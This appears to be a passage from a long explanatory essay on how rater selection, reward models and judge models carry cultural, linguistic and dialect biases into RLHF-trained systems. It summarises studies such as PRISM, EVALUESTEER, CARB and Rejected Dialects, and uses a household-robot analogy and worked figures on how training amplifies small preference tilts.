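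The InstructGPT raters who replied to a demographic survey were not mostly Western. But their nationality is a poor guide to the values in the data, because they were following OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI defined helpful, truthful and harmless answers for them, and told them not to assume that "football" means the American game. In borderline cases, they were to imagine which answer they would prefer from a customer assistant. A rater in Dhaka who follows such instructions may record the manners of international customer service instead of her own family's.

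Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, instead let their crowdworkers, mostly based in the United States, use their own common sense about what was helpful or harmless. The researchers wrote that this was enough for testing the technique, and that they had avoided the question of how deployed models should behave. Other developers have nonetheless used the resulting English-only dataset to train and study reward models.

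Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) later sought a wider pool of raters for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants talked with 21 language models, often about their values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what a good answer was. The researchers linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so engineers can treat groups of raters separately instead of averaging all the ratings. The researchers acknowledge that their sample, all English speakers, "still skews White, Western and educated".

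The other is Community Alignment, by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Its raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English. It has no raters from Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

| | Bai and colleagues | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
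| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Typical number of conversations per rater (median) | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Prompts with at least ten raters | None | None | 2,582 |

PRISM's raters have the widest range of birthplaces, but the dataset has only about a quarter of the 100,000 comparisons that Christian and colleagues needed to offset the base model's influence. A reward model trained on PRISM alone might therefore give scores that still depend a good deal on the base model.

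### What changes with the choice of raters

Kirk and colleagues used their ratings to test how much the choice of raters matters. They ranked the 21 models by participants' preferences, first overall and then by region. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are partly noise, since rankings from only 100 people varied a lot from sample to sample. But people also disagreed when they had asked almost the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants wrote similar prompts about whether God exists.

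In a further experiment, the researchers drew small groups at random, used each group's ratings to pick one model, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. This is a simple stand-in for training, where a few raters set the reward for a model that many people use. Groups made up only of men tended to pick models that suited the American population less well than those picked by representative groups. Groups of 100 white participants picked models that suited the whole population slightly better on average but left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

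No model suited everyone. The one most popular among Americans had only a 45 per cent chance of coming first against three others.

### When the options are too alike

Diverse raters can only express a preference if the options differ on it. Suppose a rater's family always waits to clear the plates until everyone has left the table, but both recordings show the robot taking plates as people finish. Whichever recording she picks, the data will contain nothing about waiting.

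Zhang and colleagues found this problem in ordinary chatbot answers. They asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose between answers written to reflect different positions on the cultural map, and choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers fell on the secular and self-expression side, a range that covered only 41 per cent of the people surveyed. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

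Developers usually sample a few answers from a model for raters to choose from. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30 per cent of the time. When they instead asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. Models can evidently write such answers but rarely do so without being asked for a range of values.

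To test whether this affects training, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the answers to PRISM's prompts that best matched a given value, such as tradition. Training on PRISM's original answers barely moved a model towards that value, even though they came from 21 models. With the deliberately varied answers, the trained model beat its original version in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the results, so its errors could affect the exact figures, but it judged the results for both kinds of training data. Recruiting raters in more countries will therefore achieve little if the answers they choose between are all secular.

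### What each stage of training changed

Besides comparisons, human input includes example answers, which developers usually train a chat model to imitate before training it on preferences. This earlier stage is called supervised fine-tuning. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after each stage, using nine small models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families.

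One test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by speakers of American, Indian and Nigerian English. Models had to name the secret word from one player's hints. The pretrained models did poorly on all three dialects, with a gap of about one percentage point between them. Further training improved accuracy for all three but widened the gap to as much as 17.1 points. In one Mistral-based model, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 36.3 points for American English, 27.9 for Nigerian and 20.3 for Indian. Later preference training changed accuracy much less, though in one model it gave American English a further significant gain.

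Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers with survey data from seven countries. Training moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia. Before this training, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans, but its chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Meta had not released the version in between, so nobody outside the company could tell which stage of training caused the shift.

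Most models got better at reading comprehension in most of the nine languages tested, although their developers had aimed mainly at English. One training set contained 13.1 per cent non-English text, which the developers had not intended, but very little of it was Bengali. Every chat model got worse at answering questions in Bengali.

In these results, much of the dialect gap appeared before the preference data was used. This weakens the explanation that narrow raters produce a narrow reward, which then produces a narrow model. An agent that starts from a chat model may therefore favour American English before it receives its first reward.

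### When a language model replaces the raters

Many developers no longer pay people to compare answers. Of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied most closely, only Llama 2 Chat was trained on human preferences. GPT-4 supplied the ratings for the other three. All four moved towards American opinion, so replacing people with GPT-4 did not prevent the shift. The models also differed in other ways, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the source of the ratings.

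AI raters have no nationality or age for a survey to record. When GPT-4 is the rater, the ratings depend on its training text, the people who rated its answers, and the prompt used to request a verdict. Most of this is undisclosed.

Disagreement may also vanish from the data when a model replaces human raters. If some households like their plates cleared early, human raters will sometimes say so, but the ratings won't show this if they come from a model that always picks the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, training keeps widening the gap between two answers' scores if every rating favors the same one, whereas the gap settles at a fixed size if the ratings are split.

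One advantage of AI raters is that developers can tell them what standard to apply. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o correctly identified which of two answers was more traditional or more secular in 86 per cent of test cases, and which leaned more towards survival or self-expression values in 78 per cent. That accuracy is useful, but errors are still frequent, and someone still has to choose the standard.

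Ryan and colleagues examined Starling, a reward model trained on GPT-4's ratings. They had it score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched Americans' ratings of 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (a rank correlation of 0.93) and matched the 2023 poll somewhat less closely (0.85). Overall, it ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. The results don't show whether these opinions came from GPT-4, the base model or both.

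The chat model trained on Starling's rewards did not adopt this ranking, and its own ranking of countries stayed close to those of other Mistral-based models. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries seldom came up during preference training, so the reward had no chance to change those answers. By contrast, if a reward model scores a household robot's manners after every dinner, a bias about when to clear the plates would have many chances to affect the robot's policy.

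## Which values, languages and dialects reward models favour

Researchers have also measured the scores directly by giving models several answers and recording which one they rate highest. When given no information about the user, the models favour secular answers. They are less accurate on questions about Arabic-speaking cultures than on most others, and some rate an answer differently when only its language changes. Most of these studies cover judge models as well as trained reward models, since engineers use both to produce rewards.

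Different faults in a reward model can produce the same low score. Suppose a household robot serves the grandmother first and waits for her to begin eating before it serves anyone else. The family is pleased, but the reward model gives the robot a low score. The model may favour treating everyone at the table alike, which is a preference for one group's values. It may lack the local knowledge that elders eat first in this family's community, and so score the wait as a delay. Or it may penalise the language of the transcript, such as Arabic or a dialect of English, rather than anything the robot did.

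An engineer could supply the missing knowledge by adding a sentence about the family's customs to the prompt. That sentence might not change a preference, and it probably wouldn't change the language.

### The default preference for secular answers

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested which values reward models favour by giving them pairs of replies to the same question. They took real chatbot questions from the PRISM study, such as "Should I believe in God?", and matched each to a statement from the World Values Survey. GPT-4o then wrote one reply closer to the statement and one further from it, without quoting it. The researchers also produced versions of the replies that were long or short, warm or cold, confident or hesitant, and hard or easy to read. Because they varied stance and style separately, they could tell whether a model had picked a reply for its opinion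 or its style.

The study tested four judge models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of Llama and Qwen) and two trained reward models from the Skywork series. In the first test, the models had no information about the user when they chose between replies. All six largely favoured replies that treated God as unimportant, expressed little national pride, gave little weight to authority and put quality of life ahead of economic and physical security. They differed most over abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted.

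These choices put the models in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the cultural map, with a strong secular lean and a moderate self-expressive one. The self-expressive lean was probably weaker because the models also tended to pick replies that expressed low satisfaction with life and little interest in political action, both of which count towards survival values.

Ghate and colleagues sorted about 94,000 survey respondents into the same four quarters.

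| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 41.0% | 12.8% |
| Secular | 17.2% | 29.0% |

The models' default therefore matches fewer than a third of respondents, and the largest group holds the opposite position on both axes. These figures describe the survey's respondents rather than humanity, because the survey sampled roughly as many people in a small country as in a very large one. They also depend on the dividing lines, which the researchers placed at the sample average.

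The EVALUESTEER scores lean Western, like the survey answers that Tao and colleagues collected from language models. The tilt therefore seems to carry over to reward models, whose scores engineers use for training. Christian and colleagues' experiments on inherited values left that question open.

The size of the tilt is less certain because one model wrote all the replies, in English, and the two sides were not always opposites. On abortion, for example, the less favoured side was sometimes only a more neutral reply, so a reward model that scores balanced answers highly could appear to strongly favour one position.

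Most of the models also favoured replies that were long, cold and hard to read, though Gemini clearly favoured short ones. Style mattered a good deal when the researchers gave the models a description of what a user wanted.

### How far a user profile changes the verdict

Steerability is how far a model's judgements follow the values it is told to apply. To measure it, Ghate and colleagues built 288 imaginary users. Each had a real respondent's survey answers, chosen to cover 18 combinations of values, and one of 16 combinations of style preferences. A full profile contained about 200 statements about the user's values and four about style. The model had to pick the reply that the user would prefer, and crossing the users with 24 questions and the versions of the replies gave 165,888 comparisons.

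With no profile, the model that eventually did best picked the right reply 42 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With the full profile, its accuracy rose to about 75 per cent. With only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent.

That last figure is high partly because the researchers kept only the questions and replies on which a strong model, GPT-4.1, chose correctly when given just the relevant statements. It shows that a model can find the right answers to these comparisons, but not how well a short profile would work on unfiltered questions. The drop to 75 per cent with the full profile is more informative. The full profile contains everything in the short one, so the models evidently have trouble finding what matters among 200 statements.

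One user, for example, said that God was not important in life, but also wanted children to learn religious faith and accepted no religion except their own. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 Mini which reply this user would want to "Should I believe in God?", and it chose the one that stressed the comforts of faith. According to the benchmark, the right choice was the reply that offered friendship, hobbies and secular philosophies as alternatives. The model chose that reply when told to reason step by step first.

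Such reasoning raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values, and the Qwen model's by 2 to 4. It did not help the Gemini or Llama models, but the researchers had switched off Gemini's built-in reasoning and limited its output length.

The example also shows a weakness in the benchmark, which uses a single survey statement to decide which reply is right, even if the user's other statements point the other way. A friend who knew all 200 of this person's answers might well have recommended the first reply. Some of the models' errors may be reasonable interpretations of a person with mixed views, in which case 75 per cent understates their ability.

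The two trained reward models were much harder to steer than the best judge, and neither got beyond about 63 per cent even with a full profile. They give a score without writing out reasoning, and Ghate and colleagues found them better at following a user's preferred style than the user's values. An engineer who wants to fit one reward to many households would therefore do better with a large judge model, at least among the six that the researchers tested.

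When the models had a user profile, their accuracy was only 1 to 2 points higher for secular users than for traditional users, a small gap compared with the errors that affected everyone. The strong secular lean appears mainly when the models have no profile, and many systems run without one.

Values lost out more clearly when they conflicted with style. The researchers had models choose between a reply that reflected the user's values in a style the user disliked and one that used the preferred style but suited the user's values less well. They described both preferences without saying which mattered more. On average, the models chose the reply with the preferred style 33 percentage points more often, a ratio of roughly two to one. For one of the trained reward models, the gap was 46.6 points. Style still won when the profile contained four statements of each kind, so the 200 value statements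 diluting each other does not fully explain the result.

If the same happened with the household robot, a family that says grace before meals and likes quick service might get a robot that serves the soup during grace. The researchers tested only written replies, so the effect on a robot is a guess. But the family's liking for quick service is visible in almost any transcript, while its religious values may matter at only a few moments in the day.

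### Local knowledge of ten cultures

A reward model can be wrong about a cultural fact, such as whether elders eat first in a given community, without favouring either custom. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called CARB to test this kind of knowledge. Each of its 8,576 items has a question and four answers, only one of which suits the culture, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

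The researchers group the cultures by language. English stands for the United States and Britain, Spanish for Spain and Mexico, and Arabic for Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. The other seven languages are Chinese, Thai, German, Russian, Vietnamese, Japanese and Korean. The study includes no culture from sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South America.

The items cover everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety, and uses of language such as idioms. For most of them, a language model wrote the right answer from accurate reference material about the culture, and other models wrote the wrong answers from material about a different culture. A question about China might have wrong answers based on material about the United States or Mexico. A model that applies American customs to every culture should rate some of these wrong answers above the right one.

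The values items differ from EVALUESTEER. They use questions from the World Values Survey, and the right answer is one that matches opinion in the country concerned. A model can score well by predicting what most Jordanians think, for example, regardless of which values it favours by default.

The best model, a large version of Qwen, averaged 76.5 per cent. Judge models took seven of the top ten places, and the best trained reward model came fifth. All the leading models did well on safety, scoring around 80 per cent, but did worst on values.

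| | German | Thai | Spanish | English | Arabic | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (judge) | 83.4 | 79.8 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 85.3 | 78.4 | 73.7 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (judge) | 84.5 | 76.8 | 72.5 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 78.1 | 73.6 | 69.2 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 75.3 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

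If these models simply knew English-speaking cultures best, English would have the highest scores. For all seven judge models in the top ten, it is among the three lowest. For the three trained reward models, it is among the three highest. Nor do the scores follow the amount of training text very closely. Thai scores higher than Spanish for nine of the ten, although far more text is available in Spanish. (Across a wider set of models, Zhang and colleagues do report better and more uniform results for languages with more data.)

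Zhang and colleagues attribute the English anomaly to the items on language use, where the four answers are all good and differ only slightly. In one example, a speaker declines a colleague's invitation to an after-work gathering. In the right answer, the speaker gives thanks, mentions other commitments and would "love to join another time". In one wrong answer, the speaker also gives thanks and might come next time. The researchers argue that trained reward models detect such differences because they learn from close comparisons, whereas judge models rate all the answers about equally. But it is hard to see what cultural mistake the second reply makes, so rating the answers about equally seems reasonable on an item like this.

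The low scores for English, Spanish and Arabic may also come partly from the benchmark's mix of questions, an explanation the researchers do not discuss. Values are the hardest area, and these three languages each have 384 values items, while every other language has 192. Suppose a judge scored 60 per cent on values and 80 per cent on everything else, in every language. If each area counts in proportion to its number of items, the judge would get 75.2 per cent overall for German and only 72.3 per cent for English.

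English, Spanish and Arabic have the same mix, so it is fairer to compare them with one another. Arabic is below English for nine of the top ten models, which suggests a real disadvantage. Spanish is above English for six of the seven judges but well below it for all three trained reward models. English therefore comes first among the three languages for the trained reward models, but not for most of the judges.

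### How much GPT-4o shaped the benchmark

Much of CARB's source material on customs and values was in English. GPT-4o turned facts about customs into questions and translated the prompts into the other languages. An item about Jordan may therefore test whether a model knows how English-language reference works describe it.

Three student annotators corrected the questions under the supervision of experts from a translation company, and three reviewed a sample of 200 items for each culture. However, they relied on GPT-4 to translate material back into languages they knew, so they could have missed an error that GPT-4 made in both directions.

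Their agreement was also moderate. The paper's main text reports over 80 per cent, but the detailed results give 72 per cent for whether the preferred answer was culturally appropriate and 81 per cent for whether the rejected ones were wrong. If people disagree this often about the right answers, no model can be expected to score 100 per cent, and an average of 76.5 may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks. The differences between the leading models, often a point or two, are too small to be strong evidence that one is better than another.

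### Cultural content and surface features

A model could do fairly well on such a benchmark without much knowledge of any culture. If right answers contain phrases like "in Chinese tradition" more often than wrong ones, a model that favours those phrases will score above chance. Zhang and colleagues looked for shortcuts like this by altering answers and measuring how much the scores changed. They used 100 items on everyday knowledge from each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.

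Suppose an answer explains that wedding guests in China give money in a red envelope. Changing "red" to "white", a colour associated with funerals, makes the advice badly wrong but keeps the mention of China. The researchers made changes of this kind to the cultural content. They also removed the name of the culture, rephrased the sentences or translated the answer, which left the content intact. If a reward model has learned the custom, its score should change a lot for the white envelope and barely at all for the other changes.

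The researchers examined five trained reward models and five judge models. Only the strongest, one reward model and two judges, reacted mainly to the cultural content. In the other seven, surface features affected the scores more than the facts did. An agent trained on scores from one of these weaker models might learn to name the family's culture often while getting its customs wrong.

The evidence is stronger for the trained reward models, because the researchers could read their scores directly. For the judge models, they used the probability the model gave to each answer, which is not quite the same as the verdict an engineer would turn into a reward. Their proposed remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a judge to write out cultural criteria before it decides.

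The researchers examined language more closely in a further test. They kept each question in its original language, translated the answer into ten languages and recorded how much the score changed. They converted the change into a measure of consistency,

$$\text{consistency} = e^{-k\,|\Delta|}$$

where Δ is the difference between the score for the translated answer and the score for the answer in the question's own language, and k sets how quickly consistency falls as the difference grows. With k at 1, identical scores give a consistency of 1, a one-point difference gives 0.37 and a two-point difference gives 0.14.

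The trained reward models that did better on CARB were generally more consistent, but the language of the answer affected all five. The best one was fairly consistent when the question was in Chinese, while the second and third favoured English. Perfect consistency may not be the right target, because a person who asks a question in Thai usually wants the answer in Thai, and a model could reasonably score the English translation lower. Favouring English when the question is in another language is harder to justify.

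### From benchmark accuracy to trained models

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's accuracy on CARB predicts its results in practice. They first tested 20 reward models and four language models with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers (here 16) and a reward model picks one. Then they used 17 reward models to train copies of the same eight-billion-parameter model on 15,000 prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.

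In both experiments, reward models that did better on CARB tended to lead to answers that did better on three other tests of cultural knowledge. In the training experiment, accuracy on CARB accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the results, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a test of general ability translated from English, accounted for less than 10 per cent. A reward model's general reputation is therefore a poor guide to how well it works across cultures, even if the model has been tested in many languages.

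GPT-4o helped build CARB and then graded the answers on two of the three tests, so any bias towards certain kinds of answer could strengthen the link. The evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4o's grades closely matched those of native speakers in a check (a correlation of 0.93), and the link also appeared on the third test, where the researchers could mark final answers without a judge.

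The experiments do not isolate cultural knowledge as the cause, because the reward models also differed in size, training data and base model. A reward model that is generally better at reading Arabic or Chinese would probably do well on CARB and also train a better model. The tests measured whether the trained models gave accurate and helpful answers about a culture, so they can't show whether the models adopted its values.

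### The same answer in another language

CARB tests each culture in its own language, so a low score for Arabic could mean that a model has learned little about Jordan or that it processes Arabic poorly. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, largely removed culture from the comparison. They gave five judge models the same material in different languages, 25 in all, and asked them to judge each version. The tasks were reading comprehension, school mathematics, translation, summarisation and everyday dialogue. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so an ideal judge would approve all of them in every language.

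To measure how far the verdicts agreed, Fu and Liu used Fleiss' kappa, which treats each language as a separate rater and corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P is how often the verdicts in two languages agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given the judge's overall rate of approval. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

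The judges' consistency was low. Fu and Liu give an average of about 0.3 in their summary, but their figures for each judge and task average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was usually the most consistent.

However, kappa can understate how consistent a judge is across languages. When a judge approves nearly everything, its verdicts in two languages will match most of the time by chance, and a few mismatches are enough to bring kappa close to zero. Rearranging the formula gives the raw agreement rate for some of the published figures.

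| Judge and task | Answers approved | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-3.5's verdicts hardly depended on the language, despite its very low kappa. The figures for GPT-4o are more worrying. If it supplied the reward for correct mathematics answers, it would give opposite rewards to the same answer in about one in five comparisons between two languages. Llama 3.3's verdicts on translations agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

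The judges' verdicts in English generally agreed most with their verdicts in other European languages. For questions about a passage, the kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. Agreement was much weaker for languages with less training text, such as Telugu. Extra multilingual training does not seem to solve the problem, since Aya Expanse, a model designed for many languages, was not noticeably more consistent than the others. Fu and Liu found no direct benefit from larger models either. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

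The format of the reward has some effect on consistency. Yes-or-no verdicts were usually more consistent than grades, probably because there are fewer possible answers. The yes-or-no reward that Kwon and colleagues introduced therefore has an advantage in consistency over a five-point scale.

An engineer can't tell from kappa alone whether a judge is biased against a language or just makes random errors in it. A judge that made random errors in Telugu would have a low kappa even if it approved Telugu answers as often as English ones. The difference matters because random errors make the reward noisy and slow down learning, while a systematic penalty pushes the agent in a particular direction.

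### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues found that the reward models they tested regularly penalised African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They compared texts in this variety with matching texts in what they call White Mainstream English. Some of the African American Language texts were machine translations, and people wrote the others.

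On average, the reward models matched human preferences about 4 per cent less accurately for the African American Language texts. They also often scored these texts lower than their mainstream counterparts, and favoured mainstream English replies even when the user had written in African American Language.

Lower accuracy and lower scores are separate problems. A reward model could rank two answers in African American Language correctly and still score both below the mainstream versions, or it could rank them wrongly without scoring either lower for its dialect. The loss of accuracy is modest, at 4 per cent, so someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the dialect causes little trouble.

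The penalty's effect on training depends on whose words are in the transcript. Suppose a family speaks African American Language at dinner and the reward model takes one point off every transcript that contains their speech. All the robot's options in that home lose the same point, so the penalty doesn't change which policy is best. But if the robot itself sometimes answers in the family's dialect and sometimes in mainstream English, and only its replies in dialect lose a point, training will make those replies rarer. Some families may prefer a robot that doesn't imitate the way they speak, but the reward model would apply the penalty whatever the family prefers.

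## How training turns a small tilt in the reward into fixed behaviour

When a reward model scores one behaviour slightly higher than another, training can lead the agent to choose the higher-scoring one almost every time. Disagreement among raters then disappears from the agent's behaviour, even if the preference data recorded it accurately. The size of the effect depends mainly on how strongly training optimises for the reward.

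### From a 70–30 split to 97 per cent

Take again the 70 raters who prefer the robot to wait and the 30 who prefer it to clear early, which puts waiting ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. If the robot starts out doing each equally often, training raises the raters' odds to the power β, which sets how much the reward counts:

$$\frac{P(\text{wait})}{P(\text{clear early})} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{\beta}$$

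With β at 1, the robot waits at 70 per cent of dinners, as before. With β at 4, the odds of waiting rise to about 30 to 1, or 97 per cent of dinners. The same raters make the same picks in both cases, and the engineer has only weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A β of 4 is lower than usual. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set the penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to a β of 10 to 100. They calculate that at those settings, a behaviour preferred by 80 per cent of raters appears at least 99.9999 per cent of the time. The same calculation for smaller majorities gives the following shares.

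| Raters who prefer waiting | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 58% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 69% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 97% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

A split of 52 to 48 among 100 raters could easily be chance, yet at the upper end of the usual range it still decides what the robot does at nearly every dinner. If engineers remove the penalty, the best policy always picks the top-scoring behaviour, however small its lead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes this limit. Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse and found that it affects under-represented groups most.

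These figures describe the fully optimised policy, and a real training run may stop well short of it. They assume that the reward model was trained on enough comparisons of these two behaviours to learn the 70–30 split accurately. They also depend on the even start. If the robot initially waited at only 10 per cent of dinners, a β of 4 would bring it to 77 per cent. If it initially waited at 90 per cent, perhaps because its pretrained model already shared the majority's habits, the same β would bring it to 99.6 per cent.

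### When following the majority helps

Magnifying the majority's preference is sometimes right. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in their training dataset, which came from Bai and colleagues, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If raters differ because they were tired or misread an answer, following the majority removes mistakes.

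Always following the majority custom can also suit more people on average when households really do disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of households want the robot to wait. If it waits at 70 per cent of dinners in every home, it follows the household's own custom at 58 per cent of dinners overall (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it always waits, that figure rises to 70 per cent. The improvement goes entirely to the majority, while the other households go from getting their way at 30 per cent of dinners to never getting it.

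The usual penalty keeps the agent close to its starting model and also keeps its behaviour varied. Slocum and colleagues propose a training method that separates these two effects. With the right setting, the agent makes each choice in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. They found that quality began to fall as they increased variety, and that a compromise between the two gave the best results. A range of answers is useful in a chatbot that many people ask about income inequality. It is less useful for a robot to vary its manners from one evening to the next, because each family wants its own custom every time, so the reward has to depend on which family the robot is serving.

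### What a reward model learns when it cannot see the group

Most reward models receive the question and the answers but no information about the rater. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the rater's choice but isn't given to the model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

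One illustration of the problem is an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students on low incomes. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little time but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could pay for college.

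Suppose reading about the grant is a one-point inconvenience for 80 per cent of students and a 20-point benefit for the rest. Mentioning it then benefits students by 3.2 points on average. But a comparison records only which answer students pick, not how much the choice matters to them, and 80 per cent pick the answer without the grant. With β at 4, a chatbot that mentioned the grant in half its conversations before training would mention it in about one in 257 afterwards.

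Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only people's choices between options can always recover the average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons. But when hidden context affects every option in the same way, like random noise, the reward model usually ranks the options in the same order as their average benefit. They also warn against just giving more weight to intense preferences, since that could give control to the people with the most extreme views.

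Their main theorem is that if raters compare every pair of options equally often, the reward model instead ranks the options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option. The majority wins when there are only two options, but may not when there are three or more.

Suppose the robot can also ask guests whether they have finished. Sixty of 100 households like waiting best, taking empty plates second, and asking least, because the question seems to hurry people. The other 40 like taking empty plates best, asking second, and waiting least.

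| Behaviour | Preferred to waiting | Preferred to taking empty plates | Preferred to asking | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Taking empty plates | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Asking | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Taking empty plates gets the highest score, although 60 households would rather the robot waited. If the question were not among the options, waiting would win. The people who decide which behaviours raters compare can therefore change whose custom the reward favours, and strong training on that reward would then make that custom the robot's habit. Raters in the majority could also put waiting first by falsely claiming to dislike the loss of an empty plate more than the question. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have an incentive to lie in this way whenever a reward model combines their picks.

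As a partial remedy, they train reward models to output a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range can reveal disagreement. They tested this on the data from Bai and colleagues, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When the model learned from one kind of rating alone, the answers' content explained 89 or 77 per cent of the variation in its scores, depending on the kind. When it learned from both kinds mixed without labels, the figure fell to 53 per cent. The drop shows that the method can detect missing information, but it doesn't identify the groups or determine which one a new user belongs to. The test also involved two sets of instructions rather than two cultures.

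### A responder trained on GPT-3's verdicts

The Ultimatum Game is a simple case for tracing how a norm passes from a reward to an agent, because economists have studied it in many societies. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. People often refuse offers they consider unfair, though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer.

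Kwon and colleagues trained an agent to play the responder, with GPT-3 as the judge. They wrote objectives for several imagined users. One user would refuse less than 30 per cent of the money, which the researchers suggest might suit a student, and another would refuse less than 60 per cent, which might suit someone wealthier. Others would refuse less than $10 or less than $100, or would accept only an equal split.

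One version of the prompt contained ten sample games, each with a proposed split, the responder's decision and a "yes" or "no" for whether that decision was desirable. Another contained one such game with a short explanation. Neither version stated the rule. GPT-3 then judged new decisions "yes" or "no", and its answers served as the reward over 10,000 training steps.

On average across the objectives, GPT-3's labels were right 91 per cent of the time, and the trained agents made the right decision 90 per cent of the time. A conventional classifier trained on the same examples labelled 67 per cent correctly. With ten examples, GPT-3 and the classifier did about equally well, so GPT-3's advantage came from the single explained example. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points.

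The finished agent rarely mixes its responses, because the learning method estimates the reward for accepting and for refusing each offer, and the agent takes whichever estimate is higher. There is no penalty for moving away from a starting model, so even a slight difference between the estimates decides the choice. Suppose a judge approved of refusing a 25 per cent offer 55 times in 100, and of accepting it 45 times. A well-trained agent would refuse that offer every time. In the experiment, GPT-3's verdicts didn't vary in this way, because the researchers collected them once for 50 proposals and reused the saved verdicts throughout training. Any mistaken verdict therefore stayed in the reward the whole time.

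### Offers and refusals in fifteen societies

University students tend to play the ultimatum game similarly wherever researchers test them. They most often offer half, their average offer is 40 to 45 per cent, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report these figures in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*. To learn whether people elsewhere play differently, field researchers ran the game with 564 pairs in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players did not know who their partners were, and they played once, for stakes worth at least a day's local wages.

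Average offers ranged from about 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to almost 60 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community. Refusal rates varied just as widely.

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
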